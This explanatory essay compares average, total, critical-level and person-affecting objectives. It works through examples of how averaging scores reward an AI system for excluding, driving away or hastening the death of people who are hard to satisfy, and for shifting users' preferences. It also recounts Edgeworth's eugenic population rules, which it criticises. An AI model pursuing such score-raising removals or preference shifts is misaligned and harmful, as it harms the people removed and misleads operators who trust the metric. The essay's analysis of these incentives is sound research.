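# When an AI's objective rewards removing people who are hard to satisfy: average-satisfaction and person-affecting scores compared

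## How a score can improve without anyone being better off

Machine learning adjusts a system to raise some number, so a designer who builds an AI system to serve many people usually has to combine how well each of them is doing into one number. That number is the system's score, and the rule for computing it is the objective. The most common rule is an average. Suppose a system serves four people whose satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 9, 9, 9 and 5. The average is 8. If the fourth person leaves, the average rises to 9, even though nobody is better off.

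To reach 9 by better service, the system would have had to lift the fourth person from 5 to 9. The average rates the two results equally. Grill (2023) observes in *The Sum of Averages* that removing any below-average number from a set raises the set's average. The average here is 9 whether the fourth person found a better service, gave up, or died.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, prove a version of this for systems that make predictions about their users. In the simplest case they study, nobody retrains the system. They assume only that groups who get accurate predictions grow as a share of the users while groups who get inaccurate ones shrink. Average accuracy then ends at least as high as it began. If two groups start at equal size, and the system is 90 percent accurate for one and 60 percent accurate for the other, the average starts at 75 percent. It rises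 to 84 percent once the better-served group makes up four fifths of the users, though accuracy within each group hasn't changed. An operator who watched only the average would think things were going well, even though in the long run only the group with the highest initial accuracy remains.

### What the score counts, and whom

Wellbeing is how good a person's life is for that person. Preference satisfaction is how far a person gets what they prefer. The two can differ, as when someone prefers another hour of scrolling to sleep but would be better off sleeping. Surveys often measure how people judge their lives as a whole. The World Happiness Report, for instance, uses ratings from people who place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

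AI developers mostly rely on users' preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer a language model might produce, and take the goal to be the highest average utility across users. The developer never observes those utilities, only which of two answers a user picked. Gölz and colleagues prove that no training method can guarantee the highest average when each user supplies a single comparison. So the score a system raises may differ from the average its designers had in mind, even if no users join or leave.

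"Satisfaction" can mean any of these quantities, and the choice affects who looks hard to satisfy. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes measuring how much using a system changes what a person can achieve, rather than the level they end up at. If the first three of the four people would have been at 8 without the system and the fourth at 1, their gains are 1, 1, 1 and 4. The fourth person lowers the average level but raises the average gain, which would fall from 1.75 to 1 if they left.

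The served population is the group of people whose satisfaction counts toward the score. It may not include everyone the system affects. A chatbot's served population may be its current subscribers, and a hospital's may be the patients on its books. Removal means keeping a person out of that group by preventing their birth, excluding them while they are alive, or ending their life.

Exclusion is the everyday way to remove someone from the score. A service can refuse people, price them out, or serve them so badly that they leave. An excluded person still exists and has some level of satisfaction, perhaps 7 or perhaps 1, but it is no longer included in the score. A person who dies loses whatever their remaining years would have held. A prevented birth leaves nobody who could complain, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss at all.

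An AI system can affect births and deaths through ordinary decisions. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of theories about how to rank populations, lists some decisions that change who will ever live: how to divide life-saving resources between the young and the old, how much to do about climate change, and whether to fund condom distribution. A system that advised on any of these would have some influence over the population its designers might later use to score it.

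A system can also raise its score by changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders trained to do well over long periods have an incentive to shift users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In that case, the fourth person stays but comes to rate the same service 9 instead of 5. This may well be objectionable, but no one has been removed, so a safeguard that only counts people would miss it.

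### Two ways of being hard to satisfy

A person's satisfaction score can be low for different reasons. An unresponsive person gains little satisfaction from each unit of resources. A high-upkeep person needs many resources before gaining any satisfaction, but then gains as much as others do.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) describes a school that has money for extra lessons before an exit exam. The school trains a model to predict which students the lessons will help, and admits those students. A student whom the lessons barely help is unresponsive. A student who needs months of catching up before the lessons help, but then learns as fast as the rest, is high-upkeep. If the school's records cover only short courses, the model may well predict little benefit for either student, and the school would then turn both away.

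An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an ordinary person gains 1 point of satisfaction from each unit of resources, and an unresponsive person gains half a point. A high-upkeep person gains nothing from the first three units and 1 point from each unit after that. If everyone gets six units, the ordinary person has 6 points and the other two have 3 each.

Bringing the two less satisfied people up to 6 would take three more units for the high-upkeep person and six more for the unresponsive person. Suppose the system instead moves resources towards whoever turns them into the most satisfaction. Each unit moved from the unresponsive person to the ordinary one raises the sum by half a point, so a system that improves by small steps will take everything from the unresponsive person. Moving one unit from the high-upkeep person to the ordinary one leaves the sum unchanged,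 since one loses exactly what the other gains. Only a system that considers cutting the high-upkeep person off entirely will find the 3-point gain from reallocating the three units that were producing no satisfaction.

Someone the system has cut off in this way adds zero to a total. They are still included in the head count used to calculate an average, so they lower it for as long as they remain in the served population.

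### Why designers reach for averages

Averages appeal partly because they allow fair comparison between groups of different sizes. Finland has just come first in the World Happiness Report's ranking for the ninth year running, according to Gallup's *Happiness Rankings Show Stability and Change*. If the ranking used the sum of everyone's ratings, India and China would lead it almost regardless of how their people answered. Averages can also be estimated from small samples, and the report's figures rest on interviews with about 1,000 people a year in most countries. A huge total, as Grill notes, may mean only that very many people have lives barely worth living, whereas a high average means that many of them must be living very well.

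The habit of averaging is built more deeply into machine learning, because training itself usually means reducing the average error over a set of examples. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) claims that average utilitarianism, the view that the outcome with the higher average utility is better, is an implicit value in almost every experiment on search engines and recommender systems.

Few of the people who run those experiments would say they hold a view about population ethics, and they don't need one for their purposes. The average is the total divided by the number of people. When an experimenter compares two systems on the same *n* users, dividing both totals by *n* doesn't change which is larger, so the average and the total always rank the systems the same way. Diaz uses this reasoning to derive one rule from the other. Experimenters can therefore use averages in standard evaluation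 without choosing between the two rules.

Rosenfeld and Xu argue that any unweighted average, however neutral it looks, implies a view about how value should be distributed. In a small example from Diaz, one system provides three users with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another provides 0.3 to each. The first system has the higher average, 0.33 against 0.30, even though it fails two of its three users. A rule that gave priority to the worst-off user would select the second system.

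The average and the total stop agreeing when the options differ in who is in the group. When the fourth person leaves, the average rises from 8 to 9 while the total falls from 32 to 27. Wolff, a philosopher at University College London, illustrates the split by noting that executing the relatively miserable can raise the average, and that creating people with only the most modest degree of happiness can raise the total. By the early twentieth century, as Grill recounts, Henry Sidgwick had noticed that his fellow utilitarians overlooked how present actions affect the number of future people, and he favored the total.

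Almost no philosopher today accepts the average as a measure of how good a population is. Engineers still use it by default, which is understandable because a fixed test set always covers the same people. After deployment, people can join, leave, have children or die partly because of what the system does, so the designer's choice of an average has consequences that it did not have in testing.

### The families of objectives

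The table lists the main alternatives. In the last column, the four numbers represent lifetime wellbeing, and the comparison is between a world where the fourth person lives and one where they were never born and the other three fare the same.

| Family | Rule in one sentence | Fourth person lives → never born |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The outcome with the higher average is better. | 8 → 9 |
| Total | The outcome with the higher sum is better. | 32 → 27 |
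| Critical-level | Each life adds its wellbeing minus a fixed amount, the critical level. | 8 → 9 if the level is 6; 16 → 15 if it is 4 |
| Worst-off-first | The outcome whose worst-off person fares better is better. | 5 → 9 |
| Person-affecting | An outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. | Neither better nor worse |

The definitions of the average, total, critical-level and person-affecting rules follow Greaves and Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*. The worst-off-first rule has two forms. Maximin, the cruder form, compares only the lowest numbers, which produces many ties. Diaz reports that on one search task, 83 percent of the entries tied when judged by their worst result. Leximin, the finer form, breaks these ties by comparing the second-lowest numbers, then the third-lowest, and so on.

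The person-affecting row would be different for a person who already exists. If the fourth person is alive and is harmed by dying or being excluded, the outcome is worse for someone, and a person-affecting rule can count that loss. The neutrality applies to creating people. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom both surveys quote, described the position as being "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

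### What it means for a score to reward removal

An objective gives a system an incentive to do something when doing it would raise the score, whether or not the system desires or plans it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) identify incentives by considering what the best possible policy under a given objective would do. They also examine whether a system can influence its score through a particular variable. For removal, that variable is who belongs to the population the system serves. The system has an incentive to remove people only if its actions can change who belongs and that change can affect the score.

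A system can have an incentive without acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that its operators judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by changing its users into ones who are easier to predict. If some types of user are harder to predict than others, an incentive to drive those users away is *present*. The incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does act on it.

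A score can reward driving away users who are hard to satisfy even if the recommender never discovers or uses that strategy. A recommender may never discover it if its training doesn't account for how its choices later affect the user base. Another may not use it because predicting which recommendations make people leave is too hard, or because a different strategy raises the score more.

In the simplest case that Saig and Rosenfeld analyse, the system has stopped learning and is not optimising anything, yet the badly served groups still shrink and the average rises.

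## Calculating what an objective pays for removing one person

The average of 9, 9, 9 and 5 rises from 8 to 9 when the fourth person leaves, even if the other three gain nothing. Usually they would gain something, because the system can now use the fourth person's resources for them. The reward for removing someone therefore depends on both how satisfied that person is and how much their resources would help everyone else. Removing a person who is as satisfied as anyone can still raise the score if the others become more satisfied with that person's resources.

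### Net contribution and the removal thresholds

Suppose *n* people share a fixed budget, such as money, staff hours or computing time, and the system has divided it so that their total satisfaction is as high as possible. One more unit must then add the same amount of satisfaction for everyone who receives anything, because otherwise the system could raise the total by moving a unit from one person to another. We call this amount λ (lambda).

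Now take away one person, whose satisfaction is *s* and who was using *r* units. The total loses *s*. The others get *r* extra units, each worth about λ, so they gain about λ*r*. The person's net contribution is the difference:

*s* − λ*r*

Total, critical-level and average scores all depend on this one quantity. They differ in the removal threshold, the level below which a person's presence lowers the score.

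Removing a person changes total satisfaction by −*s* + λ*r*. An objective that scores the total therefore rewards removal whenever the person's resources would produce more satisfaction elsewhere (λ*r*) than the person gets from them (*s*).

For a critical-level score, the threshold is the critical level, because removing a person also removes the deduction made for their life. Satisfaction must be measured over the person's whole life, since critical levels apply to lives.

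For an average, the threshold is the current average, *A*. Before the removal the total is *nA*. Afterwards *n* − 1 people have *nA* − *s* + λ*r* between them. Dividing by *n* − 1 and subtracting *A* gives the change in the average:

(*A* − *s* + λ*r*) / (*n* − 1)

The gain from removing one person is positive whenever that person's net contribution is below *A*. If the average runs over whole lives, an early death does not reduce *n*, so the formula applies only to people who are never born or never counted. In a large population, dividing by *n* − 1 makes the gain from any one removal tiny but doesn't change its sign, and a policy that drives away a whole category of people adds up many such gains.

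With a fixed budget, removing the least satisfied person and giving their resources to the others always raises average satisfaction. That person's score is at or below the average, so dropping it can't lower the average, and the extra resources raise everyone else's scores. This is true however rich or satisfied the population is. With total satisfaction, there may be nobody whose removal would raise the score.

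The total has a different weakness: the removals it rewards depend on where the satisfaction scale has its zero. If a designer adds 5 points to everybody's rating, the average and each person's *s* rise together, so the average rewards the same removals as before. Every net contribution also rises by 5, but the total's threshold stays at zero, so removing some people may no longer raise the total. Subtracting points has the opposite effect and is equivalent to introducing a critical level. A designer who uses a total has to decide what level of satisfaction counts as zero, because a 0-to-10 survey scale doesn't settle that.

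### Two people who are hard to satisfy

An invented example illustrates the thresholds. Four people share a budget of 100 units. A person who receives *r* units has satisfaction *a*√*r*, where *a* measures how responsive they are. Returns diminish, so with *a* = 3, quadrupling the units from four to sixteen only doubles satisfaction from 6 points to 12.

In the first case, three people have *a* = 3 and the fourth, who is unresponsive, has *a* = 1. One more unit is worth *a*/(2√*r*) to the person who gets it. Setting this equal for all four makes each share proportional to *a*², so the three ordinary people get 32.1 units each and the unresponsive person gets 3.6. Each ordinary person's satisfaction is 17.0, and the unresponsive person's is 1.9. Total satisfaction is 52.9, the average is 13.2, and λ is 0.265.

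The unresponsive person gets 1.89 points from 3.6 units that would be worth about 0.945 points to the others, so this person's net contribution is about 0.945. That is above zero, so removal lowers the total from 52.9 to 52.0. But it is far below the current average of 13.2, so removal raises the average to 17.3. Only about 0.3 of that 4.1-point rise is an improvement in anybody's life, since the three people who remain go from 17.0 to 17.3 each. The rest comes from leaving the low score out of the average.

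In the second case all four people have *a* = 3, but one of them needs 36 units of upkeep before gaining any satisfaction. If the system must meet that need, it has 64 units left, and the total is highest when it splits them equally, 16 to each person. Each person, including the one with high upkeep, then has 12 points. The total is 48, the average is 12, and λ is 0.375.

The high-upkeep person uses 52 units. At 0.375 points each, those units would be worth 19.5 points to the others, so the person's net contribution is 12 − 19.5 = −7.5. Removing this person raises total satisfaction from 48 to 52 and the average from 12 to 17.3.

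| | Unresponsive person | High-upkeep person |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.89 | 12 |
| Resources used | 3.6 | 52 |
| Net contribution, by the formula | 0.945 | −7.5 |
| Net contribution, recalculated in full | 0.954 | −4.0 |
| Total if removed | 52.9 → 52.0 | 48 → 52.0 |
| Average if removed | 13.2 → 17.3 | 12 → 17.3 |

So a total-satisfaction score protects the unresponsive person, who has barely any satisfaction, but not the high-upkeep person, who is as satisfied as everyone else. An auditor who looked only for low ratings would miss the risk to the high-upkeep person, because nobody in that population has a low rating.

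Removing the unresponsive person can't raise total satisfaction if satisfaction starts at zero with no resources and each further unit adds less than the one before. A person's first units then add more than their last one. Under a division that maximises the total, the last unit adds λ, so *s* can't be less than λ*r*. The argument fails if people need upkeep, because the first units then add nothing. In the example, an upkeep of more than 25 units (a quarter of the budget, or one equal share) is enough for removal to raise the total.

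Under a total score, the unresponsive person's protection from removal also depends on their getting very little, so a fairness rule can create an incentive to remove them. Suppose the rule required the system to give everyone 25 units. The ordinary people would have 15 points each and the unresponsive person would have 5, for a total of 50. Removing the unresponsive person and sharing out their 25 units would raise the total to 52. If the rule equalised satisfaction instead of resources, that person would receive far more than 25 units, and the incentive to remove them would be even stronger.

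A system whose objective is a total, and which has no duty to provide upkeep, could stop serving the high-upkeep person. That would bring the total to 52. Removing the person would then add nothing to the total, though it would still raise the average from 13 to 17.3. How reassuring this is depends on what the upkeep is. If it's a longer onboarding course, a person left at zero has lost a service, but if it's dialysis, withholding it is a way of ending their life.

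### When the approximation fails

The formula multiplies all the freed resources by λ, the value of the next unit. Each further unit is worth less to the others than the one before, so λ*r* overstates their gain. The error is negligible for the unresponsive person, who uses under 4 percent of the budget. For the high-upkeep person, who uses more than half, the formula gives −7.5, while the full calculation gives −4.0.

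An error of that kind can change the conclusion. Under the formula, removing the high-upkeep person raises the total once upkeep exceeds 20 units, but the true threshold is 25, so the formula wrongly implies that the total rewards removal when upkeep is between 20 and 25. For *n* people of this type, the threshold is the budget divided by *n* + 1 under the formula and the budget divided by *n* under the full calculation, so the gap hardly matters among thousands of people.

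A quick check can avoid solving the whole problem again. If the others' returns diminish, their gain must lie between *r* times λ before the removal and *r* times λ after it. For the high-upkeep person, λ falls from 0.375 to 0.26, so the others gain between 13.5 and 19.5 points. Both figures exceed the person's *s* of 12, so removal raises the total whatever the exact gain is. When *s* falls between the two figures, the full calculation is needed.

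A more serious failure comes from treating the budget as fixed. People work, pay fees and supply data, and removing them removes all that. If a person brings in *p* units, removing them frees only *r* − *p*, and their net contribution becomes *s* − λ(*r* − *p*). Suppose the high-upkeep person supplies part of the 100 units. In a full calculation, removing them lowers the total if they supply about 15 units or more. They would have to supply 52, as much as they use, to keep their removal from raising the average. Their satisfaction is exactly average, so removing them changes the average only through the resources it frees.

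For whole countries, the correction may be large enough to reverse the sign of λ(*r* − *p*). Eden and Kuruc (2023) model an economy in which people dilute fixed natural resources but also come up with new ideas. Their calibration suggests that, at current levels, a larger stable population would have higher income per person in the long run. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, Maskin makes the related point that people can specialise more as a population grows, so output may rise faster than population until natural resources run short. These effects give people in general some protection from an average-satisfaction objective. But a decision about a particular person depends on what that person contributes, and a hospital patient may contribute nothing that the hospital's budget records.

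The formula also assumes that each person's satisfaction depends only on their own resources, so it leaves out losses such as the grief of a removed person's family. One could subtract these losses from λ*r* if one could measure them. If a system is scored on satisfaction ratings, its score would reflect some of them, provided the family are in the served population.

### How far removal would go

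Removing one person raises the average, and with it the threshold for removing the next. In the example with the unresponsive person, removing that person raises the average from 13.2 to 17.3. Each of the three who remain has a net contribution of about 8.7, well below 17.3. Removing one of them raises the average to 21.2, and removing another raises it to 30, which is what a single ordinary person gets from the whole budget. Over the three removals, the total falls from 52.9 to 30.

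Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) state in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* that when a fixed resource is shared equally, average satisfaction is highest with a population of one, whatever the amount of the resource. If population could take fractional values, no size would be best, because a smaller one would always be better. Maskin calls the corresponding answer, a population of zero, absurd. He agrees with the economist Partha Dasgupta in rejecting the average as an objective wherever extra people always bring diminishing returns. Where specialisation matters, he adds, maximising the average does give a positive population, though a considerably smaller one than maximising the total would.

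A critical level gives answers between those of the total and the average. Blackorby and colleagues note that the higher the level, the smaller the best population. With 100 units and only ordinary people, whose satisfaction is 3√*r*, the best number of people is 225 divided by the square of the critical level. A level of 5 gives nine people with 10 points each, and a level of 7.5 gives four people with 15 points each. As the level approaches zero, where the score becomes a plain total, the best number grows without limit and each person's satisfaction shrinks towards zero. Renström and Spataro, in *The optimum growth rate for population under critical-level utilitarianism*, find the same ordering in an economy that produces goods and accumulates capital. The best rate of population growth is the maximum under the total, the minimum under the average, and between the two under a critical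 level within a certain positive range.

The total grows without limit here because of the square root, and Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, shows how much depends on such choices. He takes identical people who share a fixed amount of consumption and, following Sidgwick, counts the planet as too full when a person's satisfaction is less than their consumption multiplied by the marginal value of consumption. This is the net-contribution test with a threshold of zero. With a square root, the planet never counts as too full. It can if satisfaction reaches zero while consumption is still above zero, which means that everyone has some upkeep.

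Atkinson's illustration uses the logarithm of consumption and sets zero at 1.25 dollars a day, then the international line for extreme poverty. Net contribution reaches zero at 3.40 dollars a day. World average consumption was more than seven times that, so adding people would still have raised the total. Under the same assumptions, a person's net contribution is always exactly one point below the average, so having fewer people would raise the average at every level of wealth. Atkinson also proves that a suitably chosen satisfaction curve can make any population, however small, the best one by the total. Whether a total protects high-upkeep people therefore depends on the shape of that curve near zero, where a system is likely to have the least data.

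### Edgeworth on emigration and births

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth worked out the zero threshold for people who differ from one another. In his 1879 article *The Hedonical Calculus*, he asked how to distribute resources and labour, and what number and quality of people there should be, to get the greatest possible total happiness, summed over everyone and all time. He reprinted the article with small changes in his 1881 book *Mathematical Psychics*, where he compared the problem of distribution to sharing a fixed quantity of fuel among engines of unequal efficiency.

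He says that one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if they get more pleasure from the same means (his word for resources) and also more from each addition to those means. He saw that a person could have one of these advantages without the other. In that case, he says, roughly speaking, the overall amount of pleasure would govern the theory of population, and the gain from each addition would govern the distribution of means. In the notation above, *s* mainly concerns who should be in the population, and λ who should get the next unit.

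To find out how the worst-off would fare, Edgeworth imagines an isolated island whose resources don't depend on how many people live there. The people with the least capacity for happiness emigrate, and he asks where emigration should stop. His answer is the point at which

F(*x*₀*y*₀) − *cy*₀ = 0

Here F is pleasure, *x*₀ is the capacity of the people at the limit, *y*₀ is the means they receive, and *c* is the rate at which pleasure rises with means. The equation is *s* − λ*r* = 0 in different notation. Since *c* and *y*₀ are positive, F must be positive too, and Edgeworth concludes that the least favoured class on the island is happy. He offers this as reassurance about those who stay, but the people just below the limit, who have to go, are happy too.

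The emigrants' destination affects the total. Edgeworth suggests an "unprogressive country" where the prospect of happiness might be comparatively zero. If he had sent them somewhere pleasant, a total over everybody would have included their happiness there, and more of them might have been better off leaving. When the destination offers no happiness, the emigrants add nothing to the total because they have lost the happiness they had.

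Edgeworth then relaxes the assumption of a fixed budget and corrects for what people contribute. If one more person at the limit adds less to the common stock than they receive, people at the limit are happy. If that person adds more than they receive, people at the limit are unhappy, but keeping them raises the total because others consume the surplus they produce. An objective that maximizes the total can therefore reward keeping a miserable worker and removing a contented person who cannot work.

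His rule for births is harsher. He divides the population into sections by capacity for happiness and assumes that replacing any group of parents with an equal number of more capable people benefits the next generation. He deduces that sections above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and sections below it should have none. He can't offer the same reassurance about the worst-off here. He writes that it is by no means clear that the least favoured people of the second generation would have lives above zero, and that the happiness of some of the lower classes might be sacrificed to that of the higher.

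Edgeworth hedged these conclusions heavily. He says the rules rest on very abstract tendencies and would need changing in practice. It could not be right, in his view, to sacrifice the present to the future "without the highest scientific certainty and political security". Even in theory, the limit must lie above starvation, because people near starvation do no work and because no pleasure of the most favoured could weigh much against such privation. If the calculation led to lives below zero, political unrest would make that unattainable, so he leaves politics and political economy to set a limit above zero. He says the calculus supplies "less a definite direction than a general bias". None of these qualifications gives the people below the line a claim to stay or to have children. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, points out that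 Edgeworth was dismissive of individual rights, and interprets the lower limit as a concern for stability and maintaining the labour supply.

Edgeworth was much less cautious about who had the greater capacity for pleasure. He thought that people could already "roughly discriminate" it, that it rose with evolution, and that supposed differences in it partly justified the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. Yee (2024), in *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being*, traces this view to Edgeworth's first book, *New and Old Methods of Ethics* (1877), which credits aristocratic European societies with a superior capacity for pleasure. Yee calls the view racist and connects it with the eugenic thinking of the time. Yee also regards Edgeworth as a serious forerunner of modern research on wellbeing, a description justified by the mathematics in the same book.

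Scholars disagree about how Edgeworth's mathematics relates to his eugenics. Peter Newman (1987) thought Edgeworth started with a fairly benign utilitarianism and later added eugenics to it. Baccini replies that the ranking by evolution was there from the beginning, and that the 1879 article only made its consequences explicit. The texts seem to support Baccini, since the 1877 book already ties capacity for pleasure to a being's place in the order of evolution. But the condition for emigration doesn't depend on that ranking. It follows from a fixed budget and any differences between people, whatever their source, so a system designed without prejudices could arrive at it too. The rule for births also assumes that capacity passes from parents to children, which Edgeworth took as established.

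Edgeworth's 1877 formula for pleasure separates the two ways of being hard to satisfy. A being's pleasure is *k*(f(*y*) − f(β)), where *y* is the stimulus it receives, *k* is its capacity, and β is the lowest stimulus that gives it any pleasure. A low *k* makes someone unresponsive, and a high β makes them high-upkeep. Edgeworth admitted that he couldn't always tell how the two balanced out. Yee recounts that Edgeworth wondered whether Pongo, a gorilla then famous in London, might get a superhuman pleasure from simple sensations.

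He also saw that upkeep could count against the people he ranked highest. In 1877 he wrote that a hundred philosophers would produce more happiness than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but that the food that kept the monkeys happy might not feed twenty philosophers. If the philosophers' upkeep was high enough, removing them would raise total happiness. Baccini shows that this concern about upkeep led him to favour a happy middle class over either a small cultivated elite or a large proletariat. In 1879 he still allowed that the higher orders of evolution might need a certain amount of means before their advantage appeared, and he stated his rule about the quality of the population on the condition that this did not "give us pause".

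## Choosing between an average of the living and an average of whole lives

A designer can average satisfaction each day over the people alive or being served that day, or average it over everyone who ever lives. Someone who dies today drops out of the daily average tomorrow but stays in the whole-life average, where their early death appears as a shorter life with less satisfaction in it.

Suppose two people live for two years, one at 10 points a year and the other at 4. Adding up each person's points and averaging the totals gives (20 + 8) / 2 = 14. Averaging the points of everyone alive each year and adding the yearly averages also gives 7 + 7 = 14. Now suppose the less satisfied person dies after one year. The average over lives falls to (20 + 4) / 2 = 12, while the sum of the yearly averages rises to 7 + 10 = 17.

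### Hurka's six averages

*Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka, 1982) pointed out that philosophers had been discussing several theories under one name. Happiness is spread over people and over times, so a score has to combine it across both. Adding across both gives the same total in either order, but if at least one step is an average, the order can change the result. Hurka counts six theories with at least one averaging step.

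The table shows what each of them rewards when the life in question is happy throughout, other people remain alive, and nobody else gains or loses. Hurka left readers to work out the consequences of A5 and A6.

| Theory | Calculation | Ending a happy life raises the score if | Preventing a happy life raises the score if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Sum within each life, then average over lives | Never | The life would fall below the average of all lives |
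| A2 | Average over the people alive at each time, then sum over times | The person would be below the average of those alive | The person would be below the average of those alive |
| A3 | Average within each life, then average over lives | The coming years would be worse than the person's own past average | The life's yearly average would fall below that of other lives |
| A4 | Average over the people alive at each time, then average over times | As in A2 | As in A2 |
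| A5 | Average within each life, then sum over lives | As in A3 | Never |
| A6 | Sum over the people alive at each time, then average over times | Never | Never |

A1 is the lifetime average, and A2 is the sum of the momentary averages. Hurka thinks these two are probably closest to what philosophers have had in mind. Both face what he calls the symmetry objection, adapted from Sidgwick, which is that if persons and times pose the same formal problem, there seems to be no reason to average over one and sum over the other. A3 and A4 avoid the objection by averaging over both, but Hurka finds their results even worse. Under A3, someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness a year and can now expect only 900 should die, because the extra years would lower the average of their own life. Under both A3 and A4, humanity should die out if everyone's future will be slightly less happy than the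 past.

### Early death under the momentary average

Hurka's case against A2 is set in a very happy world, where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year. The best anyone manages today is 10. One person enjoys only 900, which pulls each year's average slightly below 1,000, so killing them raises the A2 score. Under the lifetime average, killing them lowers the score, because it removes 900 units a year from a life that still counts in the average.

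Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, shows how many people this can affect. Suppose that at every time there are people at every whole-number level from 100 to 110, and that each person's level is constant through life. The sum of momentary averages then improves if everyone below 110 dies as soon as possible, even if 100 is an extremely good life. Greaves objects that this violates the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Letting these people live would be much better for them and worse for nobody, yet it lowers the score.

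The violation can occur even when nobody dies. Greaves imagines adding misery to a man's youth and enough satisfaction to his middle age that his life as a whole is just as good for him. If fewer people are alive during his youth than during his middle age, the momentary average gives the misery more weight than the satisfaction, and the change counts as a loss. A one-point change in one person's satisfaction moves the average of 50 people by 0.02 but the average of 100 people by only 0.01.

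Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) warn in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that a population principle applied to single periods may recommend killing people whose lives are worth living. For example, the average principle applied to one period recommends painlessly killing anyone whose wellbeing is below the average, provided nobody else is affected. For this reason, they compare only complete histories, from the remote past to the distant future, using each person's lifetime wellbeing.

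Other scores can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a designer applies a critical-level score year by year, deducting 4 points for each person alive. Someone living at 3 points a year then lowers the score every year they survive, although each of those years is good for them. A plain total applied to a single year would favor the death of a patient facing a year of treatment at −5, even if twenty years at 8 would follow. Adding up all twenty-one years would correct the plain total, but adding up years wouldn't correct the critical-level score, because the deduction recurs every year.

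*Temporal Consistency* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2013) examines rules that judge each period separately, so that two outcomes differing in only one period are ranked without looking at any other. Combined with some standard axioms, this requirement avoids the counterintuitive recommendations about killing, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion that, for any population with excellent lives, some sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living is better. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson conclude that the history of a life has to matter. They prefer an axiom that lets a comparison ignore people who are already dead in both outcomes, but not anyone whose life is over in one outcome and continues in the other. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) had already used a related axiom, "independence of the utilities of the dead", to let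 history matter only to some extent.

### Why a live satisfaction metric behaves the same way

A company that runs a chatbot might survey its current subscribers every month and use the result as the system's reward. Each result is a momentary average. The system's objective is a version of A2 if training adds up the monthly rewards, and a version of A4 if training takes their mean over a fixed period. Giving later months less weight, as training often does, doesn't change which subscribers lower a given month's result.

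A subscriber who cancels is missing from the next survey, just as a person who dies is missing from an average of the living, and their earlier answers no longer count. The metric therefore stays high after the system has driven dissatisfied people away.

Keeping old data isn't enough to turn such a metric into a lifetime average. Hurka notes that some theories that count only future persons and times also require killing people who are below average, though who counts as below average is slightly different. A system has this kind of objective if it makes a new plan each morning and averages over the people it expects to serve from then on. The average it tries to raise excludes former subscribers, even though their records may still be in the database.

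Economists make similar choices, often for convenience. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, report that macroeconomists and climate economists often calculate average welfare or consumption for each period and then combine the periods. These economists' models don't always specify whether the figure for a period describes the whole lives of a generation or the current condition of everyone alive. The difference may not matter much when a model takes the population as given, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the same formula to choose policies that affect who survives.

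### When the lifetime average still favours an early death

Grill uses "Early Death" for the objection that an average improves when people below it die. He thinks averaging lifetime wellbeing easily answers this, because an early death then typically lowers the score. He allows an exception for a person whose remaining years would make their life worse overall. He finds it intuitive that an earlier death would be better in that case, but adds that this doesn't mean anyone should bring it about.

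There is a second exception if resources are scarce. Let *N* be the number of people who ever live, *f* the satisfaction in a person's remaining years, and *g* the satisfaction other people would get from the resources those years would use. An early death changes the lifetime average by

(*g* − *f*) / *N*

The score therefore rises whenever *g* is greater than *f*. Suppose four people have each had 60 points of satisfaction so far. Three have 20 points still to come and the fourth has 10, so the lifetime average is 77.5. If the fourth person dies now and nobody else gains, the average falls to 75. If that person's remaining years would have held −10 points instead, the death raises the average from 72.5 to 75. If those years would have held 10 points but the person's resources would give the others 15 points in total, the death raises the average from 77.5 to 78.75.

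In the last case, the lifetime average rewards ending the person's life even though they have a good life ahead of them. A death raises the lifetime average exactly when it raises the total, because it doesn't change the number of lives. So if the figures in the earlier four-person examples describe people's remaining years, the lifetime average protects the unresponsive person from an early death but rewards the early death of the high-upkeep person.

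An early death can also prevent births. If the person would have had children whose lives fell below the average, the children's absence counts as a gain, which could outweigh the loss from the death itself.

For a service, the permanent list would contain everyone it had ever served. A hospital scored this way couldn't improve its average by losing track of a patient, provided it counted the rest of that patient's life. It could still improve its average by refusing to admit a difficult patient, who would then never be on the list.

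### Births and the Egyptology objection

The lifetime average also treats people already counted differently from people who might be added. Hurka imagines that past lives have contained an average of 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best life today contains 1,000. Then the climate changes, winter disappears, and future lives will contain only 90,000 units. Every new life would lower the average, so the lifetime average favors having no more children and letting humanity die out. The sum of momentary averages does not, because a year of very happy people adds a great deal to the sum and a year without people adds zero.

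An average of whole lives includes the dead, so whether it is good to have a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A child with a good life might lower the average if the Egyptians lived very well, but raise it if they lived badly. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, after Derek Parfit's example.

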